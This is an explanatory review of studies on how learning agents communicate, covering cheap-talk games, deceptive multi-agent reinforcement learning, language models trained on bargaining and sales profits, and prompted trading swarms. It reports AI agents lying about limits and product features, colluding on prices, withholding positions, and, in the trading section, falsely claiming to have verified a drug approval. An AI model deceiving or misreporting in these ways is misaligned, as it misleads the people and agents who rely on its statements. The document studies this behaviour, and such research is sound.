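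The proof relies on properties that every stable code must have. States that share a message must be next to each other. The middle state must have its own message, because a message that conveys no news already produces the right action there. Neighbouring groups of states can differ in size by at most one, since a sender at the edge of a much larger group would do better to send the smaller group's message. With 21 states, the worst code that meets these conditions has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. The receiver then can't tell 0.85 from 1.00, even though the code achieves 98% of the surplus.

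The sender never reached 100%. Even when Calvano and colleagues started it with a policy of exact reports, it abandoned some of them and finished between 98.5% and 99.7%. The cause is experimentation, which makes some messages random. Suppose 10% of messages are random and the rest are exact. When the receiver reads "0.20", its best estimate is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. A sender that sees 0.20 does best when the action is exactly 0.20, and it can get closer by writing "0.15", which leads to an action of 0.185. It therefore learns to exaggerate away from the middle of the scale, even though its interests don't conflict with the receiver's. As this continues, states near the two ends come to share messages. By the end of training, random messages are too rare to matter, but the sender may be stuck using the shared messages. When the researchers reduced experimentation very slowly, to a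 very low level, the sender nearly always learned to reveal every state.

### Exaggeration that never settles

Calvano and colleagues prove that the algorithm doesn't settle on any code when the sender's bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 with 21 states). If the sender's policy did settle, it would have to be close to an equilibrium, but they show that learning moves the sender away from every equilibrium.

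The two-interval equilibrium for a bias of 0.1 shows why. The sender needs only two of its 21 messages. If it sends the other 19 only when experimenting at random, the receiver learns nothing from them and responds with 0.5. A sender that sees 0.4 wants an action of exactly 0.5, but writing "high" gets it 0.65. It finds that one of the other 19 messages works better, and the equilibrium no longer holds. The sender could avoid leaving messages unused by using several for each interval, but then any small difference in how it uses them tends to grow.

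In the simulations, which used biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender kept one or more stable groups of states at the top of the scale. Below a cutoff, its messages followed a cycle that Calvano and colleagues call an "escalator".

1. In each state below the cutoff, the sender discovers that a message belonging to a higher state brings a better action, and starts to send it.
2. The receiver now responds to that message with a lower action, because it also comes from lower states. In the higher states, the sender moves on to messages from further up.
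3. The message for the lowest states falls out of use and appears only in random experiments, so the receiver responds to it with roughly 0.5.
4. In states a little below the middle, the sender wants an action of about 0.5, so it adopts this message, and the cycle continues.

At any moment, the messages below the cutoff nearly reveal the state, and the receiver knows the current code. Both agents therefore did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original model. Calvano and colleagues conclude that a platform whose interests differ from those of its hosts would gain by letting a learning algorithm give its advice. Garrido-Merchán's prediction holds for each particular code, because no code lasts, but it is wrong if it means that communication must become as coarse as it is in the equilibrium.

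The theorem covers only the instability. The cycle and the higher payoffs come from simulations with two levels of bias and a receiver that is always up to date. Calvano and colleagues expect a receiver that lags behind the sender to learn less, and suggest that the cycle could collapse into babbling. They also found that reducing experimentation very slowly, which helps when interests coincide, lowered a biased sender's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether the agents' interests conflict therefore can't simply choose the slowest schedule.

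### When the receiver also has to learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had earlier simulated the same game with Q-learning on both sides. Their sender also had 21 states and 21 messages, and their receiver chose among 41 actions without knowing the sender's policy. They tried 51 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each level and up to ten million rounds per run.

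The agents learned to communicate about as well as they would in the best equilibrium. The sender revealed every state when its bias was very small and nothing when its bias was very large. At intermediate biases, its messages usually carried more information than they would in the best equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan note that people who play the game in laboratories also tend to communicate more than theory predicts when the sender is biased.

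Unlike the sender in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, these agents did settle, probably because Condorelli and Furlan gradually reduced experimentation to zero. Once an agent stops trying alternatives, it can't discover that a small exaggeration would benefit it. The policies at the end of training were not quite equilibria. At a bias of around 0.2, the receiver could have improved its payoff by about 10% on average by responding optimally to what the sender had learned. When Condorelli and Furlan gave the agents more time to experiment, they moved closer to the best equilibrium and the extra information shrank. Some of the apparent openness therefore came from incomplete learning, and it would be unwise to rely on it in agents that continue to train.

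Condorelli and Furlan also matched ten senders with ten receivers at random. All the senders in a run learned the same code, and the receivers interpreted it in nearly the same way. In one run with a bias of 0.1, the senders used only nine of the 21 messages. Agents with somewhat different interests can therefore develop a shared code even without fixed partners. Condorelli and Furlan warn that bidding algorithms in markets could use such a code to collude if they find an easy way to communicate. Human bidders in radio spectrum auctions seem to have done something similar by signalling their intentions in the last digits of their bids.

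In one variant, with low states more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages. This can't happen to a receiver that responds optimally, because it could always ignore them. The receiver must have been misreading the messages, and the sender seems to have benefited. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for the result.

### Neural networks with partly opposed rewards

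Earlier experiments with neural networks were less encouraging. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a set of goods. At each step, an agent made a formal proposal and could also send a cheap-talk message made of symbols with no prior meaning. Agents that maximised their own reward coordinated only through the proposals, while agents that maximised their joint reward learned to use the messages. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* reports a similar failure of cheap talk in 2019, in games where each agent has an incentive to act at the group's expense.

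The results may differ from Condorelli and Furlan's partly because the games differ. In the Crawford–Sobel model, both agents lose when the receiver makes a large error, so even a biased sender has a reason to be roughly informative. When two agents divide a fixed set of goods, an agent that reveals what it values most may only help the other drive a harder bargain. A formal proposal is different because the other agent can accept it, so an agent that proposes a division it doesn't want risks getting it. The failures could also have occurred because it is hard to develop a code by trial and error, which held agents back even when they shared a reward.

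Noukhovitch and colleagues got a more positive result in 2021. According to Condorelli and Furlan, neural networks played a version of the Crawford–Sobel game in which the states lie on a circle, and some communication developed even though the sender was biased. Theorists have not worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so we can't tell whether the agents communicated more or less than theory would predict.

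Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the messages themselves. They first trained a cooperative team on a grid, with a communication channel that gradients could pass through, as in DIAL. In two of the tasks, six agents explored the grid and earned a reward for each square they entered that no agent had visited. In another, 16 agents had to reach their own assigned squares without any two occupying the same square at once.

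Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one team member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward. They trained it both with and without the ability to send messages, while holding the other agents' policies fixed. Finally, they let the rest of the team retrain. In the table, the number before each slash is the other team members' average score, and the number after it is the self-interested agent's score.

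| Task | Original team | Self-interested agent silent | Self-interested agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a grid | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Exploring one side of a divided grid | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
| Reaching assigned squares | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The self-interested agent's score more than doubled in every task when it could send messages, and the rest of the team lost heavily. The scores for assigned squares varied a lot between episodes, but the gains in the two exploration tasks were large compared with the variation.

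To find out what the agents were communicating, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what the sender had observed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.82, 0.66 and 1.00 for cooperative agents in the three tasks, but only 0.29, 0.11 and 0.32 for the self-interested agent. In the exploration tasks, the reconstructions showed the self-interested agent falsely reporting which squares it had visited.

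Even if the low score meant that the agent was using a different code, its messages would probably still have misled the other agents, because their policies were fixed and they continued to read every message in the team's code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also found that the false messages distorted the other agents' internal estimates of which squares were already explored. Nobody had rewarded the self-interested agent for deceiving anyone, but it had no stake in the others' scores, and misleading them left more unexplored squares for itself.

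The self-interested agent gained from messages only when it competed with the other agents for something scarce. When Blumenkamp and Prorok physically separated the agents so that they didn't compete for the same squares, the self-interested agent did no better with messages than without them.

Retraining almost completely restored the team's performance and left the self-interested agent worse off than when it had been silent. This is good evidence that receivers can learn to resist a particular liar. However, Blumenkamp and Prorok left joint training of both sides for later work, so their results don't show whether the liar would have found new ways to mislead the team.

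Whether exaggeration deceives the receiver seems to depend mainly on how fast the receiver adapts. Calvano and colleagues' receiver adapts at once, so exaggeration changes what messages mean without deceiving the receiver on average. The team of agents in Blumenkamp and Prorok's study didn't adapt while the self-interested agent was learning, and that agent learned to deceive it. An organisation that deploys a trained defender and leaves it unchanged for months puts it in a position closer to that team's, particularly if the agents that write to it are still learning.

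### Why informative messages need not be honest

The studies by Calvano and colleagues and by Condorelli and Furlan show that learning senders can convey more information than senders do in the best equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan measured how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state, and Calvano and colleagues measured the payoff of a receiver that knows the code. A word swap like the one in the host example would change neither measure, so these results don't show that the senders are more honest than theory predicts.

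The table below shows the difference when messages are ordinary numbers. It gives the receiver's expected loss for several codes, assuming that reports can go above 1.

| What the sender reports | Loss if the receiver knows the code | Loss if it takes the words literally |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0 | 0 |
| The state plus 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| The state plus 0.3 | 0 | 0.090 |
| "Below 0.3" or "0.3 or above" | 0.031 | 0.031 |
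| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A sender that always adds 0.3 never makes an accurate report, but a receiver that knows this learns the exact state. The interval messages are always true, and the sender believes them, but they leave out most of what it knows. The inflated reports therefore carry more information than the honest ones on any measure. But a receiver that takes reports at face value does worse with an inflation of 0.3 than with no report at all.

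The messages in the main simulations had no meaning apart from the code. Calvano and colleagues also tried versions in which each message had a natural meaning, either because the sender incurred a small penalty for departing from it or because some receivers took messages at face value. The same patterns appeared, and the sender tended to adopt the natural vocabulary. The researchers see this as an advantage because naive receivers can understand the messages more easily. But if a biased sender uses ordinary numbers and still exaggerates, its reports are literally false and harm the naive receivers who believe them.

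Researchers have since built a benchmark that puts language models, which write in ordinary words, in the sender's role. On a network, the naive receiver, who takes messages at face value, may be the engineer who checks the logs. A coordinator that has learned to discount a defender's severity ratings will still make good decisions, so its success gives the defender no reason to correct them. A designer who wants the engineer to be able to rely on the ratings has to reward their accuracy directly, for instance with a proper scoring rule.

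## Language models rewarded for bargaining and selling

The agents in the Crawford–Sobel simulations had to develop a code before they could exaggerate. Language models already share English, so a seller can claim from the start that it can't sell a loaf for less than $2.30 when it could accept $1.32, and the buyer may take the claim literally.

Developers usually train language models to be honest before anyone rewards them for selling. A model rewarded for profit therefore starts with some tendency to tell the truth, but its training text also included a great deal of haggling and advertising.

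### Haggling over groceries

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models buy and sell cheap goods such as rice and bread. Each agent has a reservation price, the limit beyond which it would do better to trade elsewhere. For a kilogram of rice, they draw the seller's limit at random between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 is always acceptable to both.

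1. In each round, both agents send a message in English and, at the same time, an offer.
2. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers.
3. The buyer earns its limit minus the price, and the seller earns the price minus its limit. If they have no deal after six rounds, both earn nothing.

The gap between the two limits is the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared the agents' prices with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two agents' gains and in this game splits the surplus equally. They also varied whether both agents knew both limits, only one did, or each knew only the range of the other's limit. When only one agent knows both limits, in theory it should capture most of the surplus.

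Another language model, GPT-5.2, read each conversation, with both limits in front of it, and scored the informed agent's honesty:

- 0: it lies outright about its limit
- 1: it makes misleading claims that are not technically false
- 2: it withholds information that would hurt it, without misleading
- 3: it is open about its limit but still pursues its own interest
- 4: it helps the other agent even at its own expense

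A similar scale for credulity runs from 0, for an agent that questions or ignores everything, to 4, for one that trusts the other party against its own interest.

### Misleading claims that didn't pay

Five models played against copies of themselves without any extra training. The table gives the results when only one agent knew both limits.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the surplus | Uninformed seller's share | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
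|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The informed agents were generally misleading and the uninformed ones were fairly trusting, yet the uninformed agents got the better deal every time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the informed agent making concessions towards an extreme opening offer from the other side. With rice, for example, an uninformed buyer might open at $1.20, the lowest limit the seller could have. An informed seller who knows that the buyer's limit is, say, $2.55 has little reason to ask for more. If they meet halfway, the price is about $1.88. If the seller's limit is $1.65, the buyer then gets 75%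 of the surplus, close to what the Claude buyers achieved.

These results don't show that better bargainers are less honest, because when two copies of a model trade with each other and nearly always reach a deal, their average share has to be close to half, however skilled they are. The evidence for a link between profit and dishonesty comes from the training experiments.

### Training on profit alone

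Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

1. The model plays 16 negotiations in each of 64 scenarios.
2. The system scores each negotiation by the trained agent's share of the surplus, with zero for no deal, and ranks the 16 results.
3. Training makes what the model wrote in the higher-ranked negotiations more likely, and what it wrote in the lower-ranked ones less likely.
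4. A small penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the base model. It equals 0.001 times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities differ.

This reward doesn't depend on whether messages are true. If a profitable negotiation contained both a tough offer and a false claim about costs, training reinforces both, even if only the offer raised the profit. The penalty for departing from the base model doesn't protect honesty in particular, because it applies to changes in tone or price in the same way as to new lies.

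The researchers used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which restrict the size of each update in different ways. The table compares each trained agent with the base model when the trained agent was given both limits and its opponent was untrained.

| Trained agent | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in its own profit, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
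|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer went from earning 63% of the surplus to losing about 3%. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, so its profit rose less than its prices. The loss reflects the buyer's weakness as well as the seller's conduct, because the buyer had access to its limit and no claim about the seller's costs could make paying more worthwhile. A rule that blocked offers above the limit would have prevented the loss.

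In joint self-play, one set of trained weights played both buyer and seller. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO when neither agent knew the other's limit. The pair also closed fewer deals. Any deal realises the whole surplus, so total welfare equals the share of negotiations that end in a deal. In one condition, it fell from 0.900 to 0.831 with CISPO. The main text of *Used Car Salesbots?* reports a welfare loss of up to 0.14, but in the detailed results that figure is for a jointly trained seller facing an untrained buyer.

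### More lies or harder offers

The fall in honesty scores may overstate how much more the trained agents lied. In two negotiations over salt, one before joint training and one after, the seller opened with a bland message about a fair deal. Before training it asked for $5.50, and the judge scored its honesty 2. After training it asked for $7.00, more than the buyer's limit of $6.17, and the judge scored it 0. Asking for $7.00 is greedy, but it is not a false statement about the seller's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print only the opening messages, so the seller may have lied in the second round, but they say the problem lies in the offers rather than the language.

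The honesty scores of untrained opponents also changed. An untrained seller's score fell by about 0.1 in some conditions when it faced a trained buyer, and an untrained buyer's rose by up to 0.2 when it faced a trained seller. The untrained agents may have been responding to how trained opponents treated them, or the judge's score for one agent may have depended on how the other behaved. The researchers used only one judge and don't report checking its scores against human ratings.

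A lower honesty score can also mean that an agent has learned to withhold information. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that untrained models often reveal their price limits or accept poor offers within a few turns. An agent that stopped volunteering its limit would drop from 3 to 2 on the honesty scale without saying anything false. To show that training increased lying, researchers would need to report how often the agents scored 0, not just the average score.

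### Sales pitches that win over customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, counted misleading messages directly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, and instructed them to stay true to the product description. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, text feedback, it also learned to predict what customers thought of each pitch.

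El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check pitches for 1,024 other products for misrepresentation. They ran the experiment with two kinds of simulated customer, one based on short biographies and the other on demographic details. The sales gain in the table is the percentage of head-to-head choices that the trained model won against the untrained one, minus 50.

| Customers | Model and training | Sales gain, percentage points | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
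|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Biographies | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen, text feedback | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +8.8 | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama, text feedback | +7.1 | 2.44% | 3.58% |
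| Demographics | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +4.0 | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen, text feedback | +7.8 | 1.17% | 1.24% |

Misrepresentation rose in every row, but mostly by very little. El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is the relative increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o assessed each set of pitches three times, and in two of those passes the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The increase from 2.44% to 3.58% is more convincing, because all three rates measured after training were higher than all three measured before it.

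False claims can't account for most of the extra sales. If all the misleading pitches in the second row, 2.60% of the total, had won every comparison instead of half of them, the model's win rate would have risen by 1.3 points. It actually rose by 5.9. Qwen's misrepresentation also rose by more than half in a case where its sales hardly changed. Customers must mainly have been responding to something else, such as style, and the false claims look more like a by-product than the cause of the extra sales.

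El and Zou also trained models to attract likes on social media, which didn't always make them less accurate. With text feedback and the biographical audience, the share of posts containing figures that weren't in the source rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama.

### False claims without a trained reward

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were told to run a profitable business but were not trained on their profits. In the simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, language models, usually four, run rival vending businesses at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. They can email one another and transfer money or stock, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

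The researchers analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails, and a program compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. This category includes threats and price-fixing, so the figure does not measure dishonesty alone. For example, an agent that openly invites a rival to charge $2.50 for snacks is proposing a cartel, but may be honest with the rival. False factual claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, or 8.2% of all emails.

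Many of these claims may have been mistakes. A judge model read summaries of the agents' reasoning from before each email was sent. It confirmed intent to mislead in none of the 131 false-claim emails that had summaries, though it did confirm intent in 33 of 87 other misaligned emails, mainly about collusion. The summaries leave things out, so the judge could have missed some lies. It also found 69 apparently harmless emails where the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

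The false claims included 137 about payments, which the agents could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues argue that simple incompetence doesn't explain the false claims, because agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 31% of those in neutral ones. But an agent can keep a promise and still misremember what it paid last week. The recipient could presumably also check its own account for the payment, so a payment would be a poor thing to lie about.

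The study doesn't measure how much the false claims earned. Agents made $1,447 on average in competition and $3,076 when the same models ran a business alone, but the researchers don't attribute the difference to the emails. Agents that were short of stock sent more misaligned emails, but showed no clear increase in false factual claims.

These results depend less on one judge than the bargaining results do. Judges from two other model families put the misaligned share at 11.5% and 10.4%, and all three judges flagged the same 7.4% of emails as misaligned. The judges probably missed some cases, since each caught only four of the seven emails that a human had flagged in a sample of 50.

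### Whether the reward teaches lying or removes a restraint

Models that had not been trained with a profit reward already misled when asked to bargain, so they did not need the reward to learn how. *The Point of No Return* (2026) likewise collected 2,500 deceptive runs from each model it studied, without prompting any of them to deceive, in settings that included selling cars and exaggerating outside offers. It kept the same number of honest runs per model, so the collection doesn't show how often the models deceived.

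The training methods make some of a model's existing behaviour more common. El and Zou's first method, for example, can only pick the more popular of two pitches that the model has already written. A profit reward is therefore better described as amplifying misleading behaviour than as teaching it. Whether the reward also removes a general restraint is unknown, because neither training study tested its models on tasks with nothing to sell. If a trained seller still answered ordinary questions honestly, the change would be specific to selling. Researchers could also train a bargainer on offers alone and then let it write messages again, to test whether it becomes less honest even when its messages are not rewarded.

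Training can amplify lying only if lying raises an agent's reward or accompanies something else that does. *PieArena* (2026), a comparison of language models in negotiations, analysed 3,270 runs that ended in a deal. When an agent told one more lie per message than its opponent, its share of the gains was about 3.2 percentage points larger. For a more typical difference in lying, the advantage was about 1.9 points. This is only a correlation, and it excludes failed negotiations, where lying may have done harm.

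In both training studies, the receivers could not check what they were told. When one trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, the simulated customers could not inspect the case or return it. El and Zou also showed pitches to people, who also couldn't inspect the products and who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which would weaken the incentive to make them.

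The bargaining agents also had no memory of earlier negotiations, so a lie could not lose them a later sale. Repeated contact did not eliminate the problem in the vending simulation. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs, and an agent was more likely to send one if it had recently received one from the same rival. The odds of such an email fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year. But those agents were not being trained on their profits, so the decline doesn't show what a profit reward would do in a long relationship. Testing that would require training sellers that meet the same buyers again and lose business when a buyer discovers a lie.

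## What trading agents tell and withhold from one another

A buyer and a seller haggling over rice soon learn whether they have a deal and at what price, but traders in financial markets may wait months to learn whether the information they shared was right. Their reasons for being candid also vary. Analysts who serve one portfolio gain by pooling what they know, whereas a trader who tells a rival about a promising stock may lose an advantage.

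Agents that judged a trader's messages by its profits would learn almost nothing from a few days of returns. Suppose the trader's skill earns it an average of 5 percentage points a year more than the market, and luck moves its yearly result by 10 points (one standard deviation). Over seven trading days, its expected lead is about 0.14 points and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so it would be ahead of the market only 53% of the time. Even after a year, it would be ahead only 69% of the time.

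### Analysts who report to one manager

Many trading systems built on language models copy the structure of an investment firm. In FinCon (2024), analyst agents gather information, and a manager agent combines their reports and decides what to trade. According to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the manager then revises its investment beliefs based on past profits and losses. It stores these beliefs as text, and the system passes them to the agents that need them. A run of losses can therefore change what the analysts look for and report.

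FinCon's feedback is only loosely feedback on messages. It changes the text that the models read, not their weights, and a trading loss doesn't identify the report that caused it. If one analyst correctly warned of falling sales and another exaggerated demand, the manager must judge both from a single result.

In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving analysts more detailed tasks improves what they pass on. They simulated a team of GPT-4o agents that chose among 100 large Japanese companies every month from September 2023 to November 2025. Four analysts sent scores and short reports to a sector agent, which sent its own assessment to a portfolio manager. In the fine-grained version, the share-price analyst received standard indicators such as momentum and volatility, and the accounts analyst received ratios such as return on equity.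 In the coarse version, both received raw data instead, prices for the first and accounting figures for the second.

The researchers compared Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by the standard deviation of returns. With portfolios of 20 to 50 stocks, the ratio was between 0.79 and 0.90 for the fine-grained team and between 0.62 and 0.76 for the coarse one. With ten stocks, the coarse team did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each configuration ran 50 times on the same 27 months, so the repetitions measure how much the models' answers vary but don't test whether the advantage would last in another market.

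These agents received no feedback on how their picks had performed. The designers did, and they reran the simulation with one agent removed at a time. Removing the price analyst lowered the fine-grained team's ratio by 0.40 to 0.66 for portfolios of 20 or more stocks. Removing any one of the other analysts, or the agent that reported on the wider economy, raised it at every portfolio size. A report can evidently make a team's decisions worse even when no agent has a reason to mislead.

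The study also offers slight evidence about precision. When given the detailed task, the price analyst wrote "momentum" and "volatility" more often and "price" and "trend" less often. Its reports were also a little more similar to the sector agent's, scoring 0.42 against 0.40 without the detailed task. More specific messages may therefore be passed further up the hierarchy. But Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledge that language models may simply tend to use certain words, and they didn't compare the analysts' statements with the facts.

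### Training the messages themselves

The analysts in these systems follow prompts, and nobody trains them on how useful their reports were. Such training is uncommon outside finance too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of training methods, finds that explicit credit for single messages is the rarest kind of training signal. C3, one of the few methods that use it, estimates each message's contribution by altering the context. The review finds no general theory of what information such agents should exchange, or how much.

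One trading study did train the messages, though they were strings of numbers rather than language. In *Learning Multi-Agent Intention-Aware Communication for Optimal Multi-Order Execution in Finance*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave each agent one order to complete within a day, such as selling a certain number of shares. All the agents worked for the same trader, drew on the same cash and shared one reward. If too many bought at once, the cash ran out and buyers had to wait for others to sell.

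1. Each agent studies the recent market for its own stock and decides what share of its order to trade now.
2. The system sends this intention, along with the agent's internal summary of the market, through a channel that connects all the agents.
3. The agents revise their intentions over several rounds and carry out only the last one.
4. Training rewards each revision by how much it raises the estimated value of the agents' joint plan over the previous round's.

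In the first of three tests on Chinese shares, agents that shared their intentions beat the day's average price by 28.4 hundredths of a percentage point, compared with 20.3 for agents that used the same kind of channel to exchange only market information. Cash ran out 1.6% of the time when agents shared their intentions and 2.5% when they did not. The gains in price were smaller in the other two Chinese tests, at about 2 and 4 hundredths of a percentage point.

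We learn nothing about lying from this design. The system copies an agent's current decision into its message, so the agent cannot announce one trade while planning another. It can change that decision in the next round, but the shared reward gives it no incentive to mislead anyone.

No study seems to have trained language-model traders on the effects of the messages they send one another, although a review by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Trading*, covered 185 works published up to September 2026. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, came close by using reinforcement learning to train small language models to trade and set prices, but they tried a message channel only with models they had not trained. The evidence on how candid language-model traders are with one another therefore comes from prompted agents.

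### Two hundred traders with separate accounts

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study covers seven trading days, from 1 to 9 October 2026. Each of 200 agents had a paper account of $100,000, which recorded imaginary trades at live market prices. The agents came from four model families, represented by DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. Each family had five groups of ten agents, one under each of the following regimes.

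| Regime | What an agent could read from its group | Score on display |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing | None |
| Competitive board | Posts on a shared board | Own return minus the group's average, and ranks |
| Collaborative board | Posts on a shared board | The group's average return |
| Board with pings | The same, plus requests that could wake a named agent | The group's average return |
| Peer memory | Notes that the others had published | Individual returns and ranks |

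Every agent's main goal was to beat SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large American companies. The agents had no instructions to share, copy or coordinate, and they had a standing notice that everything their peers wrote was untrusted.

The competitive and collaborative boards create opposite incentives for sharing trades. Suppose one agent finds a trade that earns 5% while the other nine earn nothing. The group's average is 0.5%, so the agent scores 4.5 on the competitive board. If it tells the others and they all copy the trade, its score falls to zero, even though its own profit hasn't changed. On the collaborative board, the same disclosure raises the team's score from 0.5% to 5%. In a real market, copying could also move the price against the agent, but paper trades don't move prices.

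### What the competing agents left out

From 1 to 6 October, none of the 40 posts on Opus's competitive board described the author's own positions, compared with 43 of 63 on its collaborative board. At least three of the competing agents gave the competition as their reason for not sharing them. One reasoned that others might copy its thesis and reduce its advantage, so it decided to post "a brief, harmless calendar note" instead. It posted a list of upcoming economic announcements and invited corrections.

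The calendar is a case of withholding, unlike a seller's false claim about its lowest price. It may even be useful, but checking only whether the statements on the board were accurate would miss what the competition had changed. From 7 October, 16 of 36 posts did describe positions, but mostly ones the posting agent had already sold, when disclosure could do it little harm.

The displayed scores can't have started this behaviour, because the first scores other than zero reached the groups only on 4 or 5 October. Describing the board as competitive was apparently enough to start it. Other families reacted differently. DeepSeek's agents described their positions in 49% of posts on the competitive board and in 34% to 44% on their collaborative boards. Grok's agents did so in under 1% of competitive posts and in 15% to 34% of posts on other boards. Sol's agents rarely did so on any board.

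The main weakness of this evidence is that each family had only one group under each regime. The 40 posts came from ten agents that read one another's work, so one early calendar note could have set the pattern for the rest. Fayaz and colleagues also noticed the difference only afterwards. The regimes combined a channel, a description and a score, any of which could have contributed to the difference. The recorded reasons make competition a plausible cause for Opus, but we would need several groups under each regime to know how reliably it leads agents to withhold information.

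Competing agents also made at least one claim that looks worse than withholding information. Four Sol agents on the competitive board said a drug approval was verified after their own searches of the regulator's records had found nothing. The approval may have been real, but their account of what they had checked was wrong. It is unclear from the available evidence whether they knew it was wrong.

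### An old attack that became news

Agents with no apparent wish to mislead also passed on false information. On 6 October, a DeepSeek agent in the peer-memory group received a news item, dated the previous day, about an Iranian attack in Kuwait that had killed six American soldiers. The attack had happened in March, but the agent took it for a new one, which supported its decision to hold energy stocks as a hedge.

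- At 13:01, it published the attack in its notes as a sign of fresh escalation.
- Less than a minute later, a second agent received the notes. It published the claim as its own 2 minutes and 20 seconds after the original. A third used the claim in its reasoning.
- About seven and a half minutes after the original, a fourth agent published a correction, having done its own research and traced the deaths to March.
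- The next day, the first agent received the correction. Every later version of its notes, up to 9 October, still described a new attack.

The first message was probably honest but inaccurate. The later ones are harder to classify. The platform's records prove that the correction was in the text the agent received, but a language model can overlook part of a long text. If the agent took in the correction, its later messages were dishonest; otherwise it was repeating a mistake.

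Other claims lost their qualifications as agents passed them on. On one DeepSeek board, an agent's research established a bond yield's range only until about midday, but its public summary applied that range to the whole day. Another agent then skipped its own check because the summary seemed to make it unnecessary. On a different board, an agent counted a peer's repetition of a claim as further confirmation.

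Counting a repeated claim as independent evidence can create a lot of false confidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is right 80% of the time. If two independent sources support the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second source copied the first, the probability is only 80%.

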